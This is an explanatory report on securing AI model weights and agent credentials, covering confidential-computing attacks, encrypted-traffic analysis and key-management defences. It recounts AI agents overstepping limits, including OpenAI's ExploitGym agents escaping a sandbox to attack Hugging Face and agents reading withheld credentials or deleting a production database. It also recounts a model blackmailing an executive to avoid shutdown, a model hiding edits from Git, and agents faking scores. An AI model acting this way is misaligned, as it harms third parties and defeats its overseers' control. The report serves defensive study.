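If each server independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of a thousand servers is compromised is 63%. The company could give each data centre its own encrypted copy of the model and its own key. It could then cut off one site without replacing the copies and keys at the others, but an attacker who decrypted any one copy would still have the whole model.

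### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD have declined to treat the 2025 attacks as flaws. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It said it had published this limit in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations.

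A software update would not help much. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Some newer Xeons have an optional *cryptographic integrity* mode, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that in a DDRop attack, this mode stops the attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine.

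The vendors stated the limit in advance, but cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection even from themselves, and they own the buildings that house the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways for an attacker to reach it: through a technician with access to the racks, by tampering with equipment during delivery, or through a legal order. The forum post counters that big data centres are hard to enter, with armed guards, biometric checks and, at Google, six layers of physical security. An attacker would need several people to carry out an interposer attack there, and any of them might reveal it.

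That defence is much weaker when the model runs in the hospital's own data centre, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture, because the hospital has physical access to the servers and can take as long as it likes. Encryption that is good enough to protect a hospital from a cloud company's technician may not protect an AI company from the owner of the machine. RAND's SL4 calls for an enclave that withstands physical attack, which these servers do not provide.

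The main response so far has been to establish where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now verify a machine's location or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. In July 2026 three Intel engineers published a draft format for this purpose, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. An owner, such as a cloud company, signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it, and the hospital's software can check that statement along with the attestation.

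Without such a statement, a quote from a rented server can look the same as one from a machine in somebody's basement. According to the forum post, this was true of Google's ordinary TDX machines when it was written, although Google was working on a fix. Microsoft's cloud already signed a statement that the machine was its own, but made other parts of the evidence harder to inspect. One reader asked whether the advice meant giving up on enclaves and trusting the cloud companies. The author answered that the attestation didn't show who had physical custody of the machine, and that these companies could vouch for that.

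An ownership statement does not protect the hospital if someone pressures the owner. The post cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, argued that the technology's real purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That goal is more modest than eliminating the need to trust the cloud company, and the past year's evidence supports it better.

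### Attacks that need no physical access

A malicious cloud administrator can sometimes break these protections without using a circuit board. In an attack called Fabricked, researchers misdirected memory traffic inside AMD processors while the machine was starting. Tom's Hardware reports that this gave the host full access to a confidential VM's memory and let it forge attestations. The attack worked every time, without running any code inside the VM.

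AMD traced the problem to a missing check in its firmware, so unlike the interposer attacks, it can be fixed in software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the flaw at 5.9 out of 10. The score is moderate partly because the attacker needs administrator rights, which normally makes a flaw less serious. That is a poor guide for confidential computing, because the enclave is meant to keep administrators out.

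*Mior* (September 2026) described another attack on the same internal connections. When AMD's security processor writes the tables that protect each virtual machine, the writes go to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks still pass even though the protection is missing. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation, as with Fabricked.

*SKYFALL* exploits a shortcut in AMD's cache, the small, fast memory inside the processor. The processor uses a short hash of an address to predict where in the cache its data is. Two addresses can share a hash, and privileged software can use such a collision to read fragments of data it isn't allowed to access. The researchers extracted data from confidential VMs this way.

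Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google showed that a malicious host can get around Intel's protections by inferring secrets from a program's pattern of memory use, without decrypting anything. In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance to write software whose memory use does not depend on the secret. This makes whoever writes the inference code responsible for preventing the leak.

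Attacks that at first require physical access can later be carried out in software. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Birmingham presented a way to bypass Windows 11's strongest protections by rewriting the information that a memory module reports about its own size, which makes the computer use two addresses for the same piece of memory. Earlier versions needed a screwdriver, Tom Chothia says in Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, but "this one just needs a script". The attack affects certain consumer memory modules, and the team did not aim it at server enclaves, so it is a warning about how attacks are developing rather than a break of confidential computing.

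The protocol that connects a customer to an enclave can fail too. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of *attested TLS*, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection without breaking the cipher, so that the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects systems including Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

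### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper on the hospital's line to the AI company cannot read the packets but can see how large they are and when they arrive. AES in its usual network form does not hide length. Apart from a fixed addition,

length of c = length of m.

Packet sizes and timing reveal more in chatbot traffic because chatbots usually *stream* their answers, sending each word or fragment as soon as the model produces it. A long medical term makes a larger packet than "the", and the gaps between packets depend on how fast the model produces tokens, so each answer creates a pattern of sizes and gaps.

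In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether this rhythm reveals the topic of a conversation. They analysed encrypted traffic from 28 popular language models and tried to pick out conversations on a chosen subject. Their usual measure combined *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are on the subject, with *recall*, the share of conversations on the subject that get flagged. A perfect score would be 100%, and the attack scored above 98% against many of the models.

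On a real network, irrelevant conversations would far outnumber relevant ones, so the researchers also simulated 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target. For many models, they could still find 5 to 20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, with 100% precision. Given a million ordinary conversations and a hundred about money laundering, a watcher would flag 5 to 20 conversations, all of them about money laundering. That might be enough for a government looking for dissidents, even though it would miss most of them.

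With this attack, a watcher can recognise topics they have chosen and prepared for, but cannot recover the words, so the patient's name and test results remain secret. For a hospital, the topic alone may be sensitive. For example, a clinic's traffic might suggest that a doctor is asking about HIV treatment shortly after a well-known patient arrives.

McDonald and Bar Or tried three countermeasures: adding random padding to packets, sending several tokens at a time, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The hospital's assistant has an easier option than a public chatbot because nobody needs to watch a summary appear word by word. If the service waits for the full answer and pads it to a standard length, an attacker has little to analyse except the time of the request. This makes users wait longer and wastes some bandwidth. Enclaves do not solve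 the problem, since Cohere's encrypted service also leaves the time and size of requests visible.

### Faults in the code and faults in the cipher

None of these attacks broke AES, so fixing the flaws they exploited doesn't require a new cipher. AMD can repair a missing check with a firmware update, but fixing deterministic memory encryption will probably require new chips. A break of AES would affect stored files, network traffic and enclaves everywhere at once, and every organisation would have to replace the cipher.

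AI is useful for finding faulty code because that work is largely reading. In 2025 Google reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages Intel's confidential virtual machines. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) describe using Google's Gemini model for analysis and its NotebookLM tool alongside other methods. They concentrated on new features, including one that moves a running virtual machine between hosts. That feature is a natural place to look for faults because it has to take protected memory out of one machine and rebuild it in another.

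Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro off the shelf. The researchers also read the code by hand and wrote their own testing tools, and Intel's engineers advised them, so the review does not measure what the AI could have found alone. But the module's code was already public, so an attacker with a capable model could have studied the same version. A firmware flaw found that way would be useful to anyone who controls a host.

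### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and AES

Finding a fault in code does not affect the mathematics of a cipher. The October 2026 result concerned the mathematics, specifically a problem called *3-SAT*. Each variable in 3-SAT is true or false, and each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition at once, or to prove that none exist. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

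Methods faster than trying every possibility have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially, as 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The notation 2^o(n) means that the running time is 2 to the power of a quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

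A cipher is a long series of simple logical operations, so the search for a key can be written as a 3-SAT problem. Suppose an attacker has one block of plaintext and the matching ciphertext. They can assign a variable to each unknown bit of the key and each intermediate result, then write conditions requiring every operation to be carried out correctly. Any solution contains a key that turns the plaintext into the ciphertext.

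The attack is hard because it involves thousands of variables. AES-128 has a 128-bit key, but it also sends bytes through a substitution table 200 times, 160 for the data and 40 to prepare the key for each round. Each pass produces eight new bits, which adds 1,600 variables. Breaking the table and the mixing steps down into conditions of three variables each adds thousands more.

Take n = 10,000 as a round number, and suppose that the new algorithm had f(n) = n / log₂ n. This function satisfies the definition, because it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. The attacker would then need about

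2^(10,000 / 13.3) ≈ 2^750

steps. Trying every key takes at most 2^128. The clever method would be slower than the crude one by a factor with more than 180 digits.

If f(n) were a slower-growing function, such as exactly √n, the attack would take 2^100 steps, which is fewer than trying every key but still far beyond any computer. If it were 2√n, the attack would take 2^200 steps and again be useless. The statement "3-SAT has a 2^o(n) algorithm" is compatible with all three functions. To find out whether a particular algorithm threatens AES, a cryptographer has to work out its running time on the actual problem, including the constant factors that the notation leaves out.

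The hypothesis never guaranteed that AES was safe, because it described how running times grow as problems get larger without limit, and AES-128 has one fixed size. Confidence in AES comes from more than two decades of experts attacking it without finding a practical shortcut. An AI model might find one by exploiting the cipher's particular structure, though that would be a separate discovery from the refutation. The refutation does make it harder to dismiss that possibility just because people have long failed to solve a problem.

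RSA, a form of public-key cryptography, is a precedent for encryption remaining usable after better attacks are found. It depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and mathematicians have long known methods for this that take less than exponential time. Engineers responded by using longer keys, which made RSA less efficient but kept it usable. A 2,048-bit RSA key is roughly as hard to break as a 112-bit key for a cipher like AES.

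The refutation left open P versus NP, the larger question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A practical algorithm proving that P equals NP would break nearly all encryption that relies on short keys, since anyone can quickly check whether a key is right. The new result falls far short of that, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than the "quick" methods that P refers to.

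### Ciphertext that waits

A break decades from now could still expose data encrypted today. An eavesdropper can record the hospital's traffic now and decrypt it when a better algorithm or machine becomes available. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Changing the cipher protects only messages sent after the change, because the eavesdropper may already have copies of the earlier ones.

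The most likely weak point is the public-key step that computers use to agree on an AES key. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods commonly used for this step, but it would have much less effect on AES itself. An eavesdropper who had recorded the whole connection could use such a computer to recover the AES key from the opening exchange and read the rest.

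The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the urgency as a simple inequality. Data is at risk if

x + y > z,

where x is how long it must stay secret, y how long the organisation needs to change its encryption, and z how long it will take someone to build the means of breaking the old kind. Suppose a child's medical record must stay private for 70 years, the hospital needs five years to update its systems, and a suitable quantum computer is 20 years away. The last records sent under the old encryption would then lose their protection 55 years too early. Model weights may be worth stealing for only a few years, so for them the sum can come out differently, unless the model has dangerous abilities that stay dangerous.

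For weights, the most important message to protect is the one that carries the data key from the key server to an enclave. An attacker who recorded that message and copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage could decrypt terabytes of weights by breaking only the public-key protection on a few dozen bytes. The model's owner could later delete the master key or change the policy, but neither would protect the message already recorded.

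NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant public-key methods in 2024, and organisations can run one of them alongside an older method so that an attacker has to break both. Combining them is also sensible because the main new methods rely on lattice problems (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions), and these problems have had less scrutiny than factoring. If AI speeds up mathematical research, it may find weaknesses in the newer methods first.

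### What a model could do by itself

The hospital's model runs inside the enclave and can't plug a board into a server. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail require a person at the machine with equipment. DDRop requires a person only for the installation. After that, any program that controls the host, including an AI agent, could carry out the attack.

Fabricked, Mior and SKYFALL can be carried out without visiting the machine, but they require privileged access to the host. An assistant that summarises records does not have that access, and running inside a confidential VM does not provide it. An agent that maintains a cloud company's servers might well have it. If so, the company should treat the agent like a human administrator and assume that it could attack the enclaves on the machines it manages.

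Any program that can watch the network, AI or not, can use the traffic analysis in *Whisper Leak*. Mathematical attacks need only the ciphertext and enough computing power, so a model could search for them on any computer where it is allowed to run long calculations.

These attacks would help the assistant only to reach data that nobody has sent it, such as another patient's file or another customer's prompts. Even then, misusing a credential that grants too much access would usually be easier than breaking an enclave.

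## What have AI models done with access and credentials within their reach?

In the incidents companies reported in 2026, AI agents got into systems they weren't supposed to reach without breaking a cipher. They used access someone had given them, found credentials nobody had issued to them, or exploited broken controls, such as a server that didn't check who was making a request. The credentials they found were often access tokens, which are strings that a program presents in place of a password.

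### Tests with invented companies

In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Encrypting the mailbox would have made no difference, because reading the mail was the model's job. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real office.

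Later models did better on related measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model showed less than half as much deceptive behaviour as Claude Opus 4.6 and improved further in areas such as self-preservation. Most problems that companies reported in 2026 came from models going too far to finish an assigned task.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido, which built an imitation gym booking system with two faults and connected Claude Opus 4.6 to it through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act as a personal assistant. The gym's website stopped members from booking more than a week ahead, but the server behind it accepted any date. The model got around this limit in nine of ten runs. The server also let any logged-in member cancel anyone else's reservation,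 and the model did so in two runs. Nobody had told it to exploit a fault.

Aikido was recreating a real case. Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, was fourth on a waiting list for a gym class and asked his OpenClaw assistant whether it could move him up. The assistant cancelled the reservation of the person at the top, which moved Bird up to third. Willison (2026) quotes the assistant's report that the system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations".

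Encrypting the connection to the gym would not have stopped the cancellation, because encryption protects any request in transit, honest or not. Bird's login was also valid. The system had established who he was (*authentication*) but had not checked what he was allowed to do (*authorisation*). TechRepublic notes that this kind of missing check came first in a 2023 ranking of security risks in such interfaces.

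Aikido tested one version of one assistant against one application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Its researchers thought more reasoning would probably lead to more refusals.

The same model has also kept secrets within its reach. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant running Opus 4.6 a file of secrets and invited people to extract them by email. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials in response to an email. Willison (2026) reports that 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. Those requests came from strangers, whom the model had been told to distrust, whereas at the gym it was trying to please its owner.

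### Credentials in a program's memory

The hospital's model never sees the password for the mail server, because the software around it logs in on its behalf. This separation fails if the model's tools can look inside that software. Anthropic found that, during testing and early use, earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview inspected the memory of other running programs and obtained credentials for messaging services, source code storage and Anthropic's own model service. The company had deliberately withheld these credentials from the model.

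The credentials were readable because a program can't log in with ciphertext. It may store its password encrypted on disk, but it has to decrypt the password before using it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. Operating systems separate the programs of different users, but they often let one user's programs read each other's memory, since programmers need this for debugging. An agent with a command line often runs under the account of the person it works for, so the operating system treats it as one of that person's programs.

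Moving everything into a confidential VM would not help, because the agent would be inside the protected boundary with the mail software. The hospital would have to separate the agent from the mail software, or keep the password in a device that never releases it.

Some of the attempts came after the surrounding software had warned the model not to work around an obstacle. In one case, a version of the model altered a running program to try to change where that program sent data. In another, it edited files without permission and then kept the changes out of the project's Git history. Git identifies each recorded version of a project by a hash, which can reveal tampering with that version but not changes that were never recorded.

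Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. But in the cases of concealment, the model's internal activity showed patterns associated with deception and avoiding suspicion, so the model probably did not simply misunderstand. Anthropic has not seen the final version do anything as severe.

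### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The largest case began as a test of hacking skill. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, the *flag*, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible.

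OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left out the safeguards of its commercial products, including filters that block hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model run with reduced safeguards, also took part.

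The agents could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package store hosted by OpenAI. They used it to exchange messages and then to get out of their environment. Many then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

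The table sorts the main steps by how the agents gained access.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Kind of access | Keys and signatures involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Left messages for each other in the package store | Legitimate access | They used a shared credential as issued |
| 26 June | Became administrators of the store | Broken control | The store accepted a forged token with an invalid signature |
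| 8–9 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt store | Broken control | None stood in the way |
| 10 July | Collected 14 Hugging Face users' tokens | Found credential | The tokens were readable in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials | Broken control | The server held them in readable form for its own use |
| 11–13 July | Entered more servers, a private network and code stores | Mostly found credentials | The credentials were valid |
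| 13 July | Copied the package store's signing key | Broken control | Tokens forged with it had valid signatures |
| 19 July | Regained administrator access to the store | Found credential | An encrypted signing key and the means to decrypt it were both readable |
| 19 July | Read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets service | Found credential | The service answered a caller with valid credentials |

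The first step required no flaw, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for installing packages, and that credential also let them write files. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and answered them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after the agents' activity brought the store down. The agents then started writing messages in folder names, which METR says required only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

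The 14 Hugging Face tokens worked for the agents because anyone who has such a token can use it. An agent posted them to the message board for the others to use. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own settings, including credentials. The server, like the programs in Anthropic's case, needed these in readable form.

The agents also obtained a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network meant to keep outsiders away from internal systems. They used it to enrol a machine they controlled. The VPN then accepted that machine as part of the internal network and encrypted its traffic too. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private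 code repositories.

### Signatures, secrets and an encrypted archive

Two of the attacks on the package store defeated digital signatures in different ways. On 26 June an agent submitted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature. An old part of the program should have rejected the token but instead returned a new one with administrator rights and a valid signature. The fault was in how the program used signatures, not in the mathematics behind them.

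On 13 July the agents stole the private key itself and used it to forge tokens that passed the store's check. Researchers had similarly used a stolen key to forge enclave attestations that passed verification.

Six days later, agents running another unreleased model found remnants of the earlier attack in a part of the store that anyone could read. These included an encrypted signing key and the material needed to decrypt it. They decrypted the key and made themselves a new administrator token. Encryption failed here for the same reason it fails when a thief steals a drive that also holds its decryption key.

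On the same day, agents took tokens from a compromised machine and used them to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Cloud secrets services normally store secrets encrypted and return them decrypted to any caller their policy allows.

The agents also used encryption. On 12 July one of them downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive of test material from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Anyone could download them, but only someone with the key could read them. A security tool that checked traffic for known files would not have recognised the archive.

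The way ExploitGym generated its flags helps explain why the attack happened. METR found that it used a keyed hash, which should be impossible to reproduce without the secret key. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out the calculation, and one of them confirmed the result with the default seed. They could then produce the flag for any task without solving it.

However, the agents expected the scoring program to read their records and disqualify a flag obtained this way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for the solutions themselves. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

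### Detection and repair

OpenAI had early warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. They advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after another alert, and announced this the next day. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

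Responders removed the package store from the research environment and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI has since restricted network access, moved risky workloads into stronger sandboxes and expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

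OpenAI also moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. Encrypting the weights can stop people and programs without the key from restarting the model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

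In all four incidents, the model's task was to break into an invented target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models therefore didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

| Model | How it got into a real system | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Found credential: a password in a file | No. It had tried eight times to give up the task, but the command didn't work |
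| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broken control: flaws in the website of a company with nearly the same name as the target | No. Its reasoning described the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found credential: it published a malicious software package, and a security company's scanner ran it and leaked credentials | No. The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Both: credentials on an exposed page, and a flaw in a web application | Yes, after it recognised a real company |

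The models could have used encryption to tell that these systems were real. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a recognised authority, and the certificates here were genuine. Mythos 5 didn't recognise the authorities and took this as a sign that the internet was simulated. The research model found that one authority's certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but still concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet.

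In July Anthropic called the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It withdrew that judgement in September after more experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged that the evidence came from real systems only about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

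The model that stopped is less reassuring than it first seemed, because when Anthropic restarted it many times from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. When its instructions offered an approved way to give up, it always abandoned the task within four turns of losing its original target.

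Opus 4.7 responded mainly to signs of whether it had permission. In replays, it acted against the real company 69% of the time, and evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. The replays began from existing records with simulated responses, so they show which changes matter more reliably than they predict how often a model would attack.

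Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the test, but Claude Opus 5 still did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only when they correctly said in their reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test and had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain this case.

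### How much the incidents prove

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was assigned to break into something with the usual safeguards off, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often an assistant that summarises records would misuse a password. The figure of six runs out of 141,006 can't be used that way either, because it depended on which runs had a working route to the internet.

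Models have also behaved this way outside hacking tests. Bird wanted a place in a gym class, and the early versions of Mythos Preview took credentials while working on other tasks. Anthropic also gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found a model pursuing an aim unrelated to its task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in partly to help the other agents. About 7% of the records METR examined contained at least one result that an agent had faked, apparently while testing ways to fool the automatic scoring.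 Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials whatever the agents had wanted them for.

The investigations have limits too. The companies examined their own models, and Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and couldn't run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

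The break-ins depended heavily on software flaws and configuration mistakes that a capable human intruder could also have exploited. Better maintenance would have prevented some of them, but OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown flaws, for which no repair yet existed. Repairing flaws would not have prevented the first message board, because the agents built it with a credential that OpenAI had given them.

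## Can key management limit what an AI agent does with its credentials?

The credential that OpenAI's agents used for their first message board let them write files, though they only needed to install packages. Key management includes deciding what a credential allows, who holds it and when it expires. Under the usual rule, *least privilege*, each program gets only the access its task needs. This rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because the agent chooses its own steps.

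### Knowing a key and using it

Suppose the hospital also has an agent that pays suppliers, and the bank accepts any payment order signed with the hospital's private key. If the agent can read the key, it can copy it to another computer and sign orders there for as long as the bank accepts the key. An HSM prevents this by keeping the key inside a device that computes

s = Sign(k, m),

where m is the payment order, k the private key and s the signature. The agent supplies m and gets s back without ever learning k.

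An AI agent can still get bad orders signed when the key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM). If an authorised agent submits an order to pay a million dollars to a stranger, the HSM returns a valid signature. The device checks whether the caller may use the key, and in many set-ups it receives only a hash of the order, which doesn't reveal the amount.

The HSM does let the hospital cut off the agent's access, so that it can't sign anything new. But signatures the agent already has remain valid, so it could collect signed orders in advance and use them later, unless each order carries a date after which the bank rejects it.

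Passwords and access tokens need a different arrangement, because a program has to present them to the other system. The hospital can put a *proxy*, a separate program, between the agent and the bank. The agent sends its request without the token, and the proxy adds it and forwards the request. The model can't paste a token into an email if the token never appears in its input. *Artificial intelligence agents need access, not secrets* (Berzinski, 2026) summarizes the idea in its title.

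The proxy should run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under an account that the agent's tools can't inspect, because early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took credentials from other programs' memory. Like the HSM, the proxy doesn't stop harmful requests that its rules allow.

### What a payment token can lose

Many access tokens are short, cryptographically signed texts that list who may do what, on which server and until when. If a hospital gives an agent a token for bank payments of up to 500 dollars, the signature stops the agent from changing the limit to 5,000. The limit itself is a policy that someone at the hospital has to choose and the bank's software has to enforce.

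Suppose the agent may send at most 500 dollars per payment and 20 payments an hour, on a token that lasts 15 minutes. The agent starts paying a fraudster just after receiving a new token, and the hospital refuses to renew it. The worst loss is

500 dollars × 20 payments per hour × ¼ hour = 2,500 dollars,

or five payments. This assumes that the bank spreads the hourly allowance evenly. If the agent can use the whole allowance at once, it can send 20 payments in the first minute and the loss is 10,000 dollars.

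The loss also depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. If the hospital takes two hours to stop renewing tokens, and the last token may run for another 15 minutes, the agent could make 45 payments in that time, for a loss of 22,500 dollars. The bank should count payments per account as well as per token, because ten agents with the same limits could lose ten times as much.

If the agent instead has a token with no limits that is valid for a year, it can empty the account with its first payment, so noticing quickly no longer helps. Anyone who copies the token can wait until the account is full, because the token will still work months later unless the hospital revokes it. Even with the original limits on amount and rate, a token valid for a year would allow 175,200 payments worth $87.6 million.

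Short-lived tokens help only if each renewal is meaningfully checked. Many systems give a program a second, longer-lived credential, called a *refresh token*, for obtaining new access tokens. If the refresh token is stored where the agent can use it and the server renews access automatically, the agent effectively has long-term access.

### Binding, identity, approval and revocation

Most access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who has them, like the Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found. A token can also be bound to one machine. The token identifies a public key, and the machine signs each request with the matching private key, ideally kept in a chip that it can't be copied from. A copy of the token won't work on another machine, but an agent on the bound machine can still use it.

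Separate identities let the hospital tell its agents apart. If twenty agents share one credential, the hospital can't tell from the log which of them made a payment, and it can't cut off one without stopping the other nineteen. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists several companies that asked for unique credentials for each agent and "machine-speed revocation". One of them, Ericsson, described agents as "new insiders".

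For large payments, the hospital can require a second party's approval. The approver should sign the exact amount and recipient, so that the agent can't get approval for one payment and send another. The agent should have no way to use the approver's signing key, because otherwise it could approve its own payments.

| Tool | What it limits | Cryptographic part | Policy part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Copying the key | Signing inside the device | Who may request signatures |
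| Proxy | The model seeing the credential | Usually only the encrypted connection | Which requests to forward |
| Short-lived, narrow token | Kind, size and duration of misuse | Signature on the token | The limits and the expiry time |
| Machine-bound token | Use of a stolen copy elsewhere | Signature on each request | Which machines to enrol |
| Separate identities | Confusion over which agent acted | A key or certificate for each agent | What each agent may do |
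| Second approval | Large or irreversible actions | The approver's signature | Which actions need approval |
| Revocation | Use after something goes wrong | Sometimes a signed revocation list | When to revoke, and who decides |

Revoking a signed token may not take effect immediately. A server can verify the token quickly without contacting its issuer, but this check doesn't show whether the issuer has revoked it. Unless the server also looks up the token's status at each request, a revoked token will work until it expires.

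### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's test environment. He said the agent, on its own initiative, deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to fix the problem.

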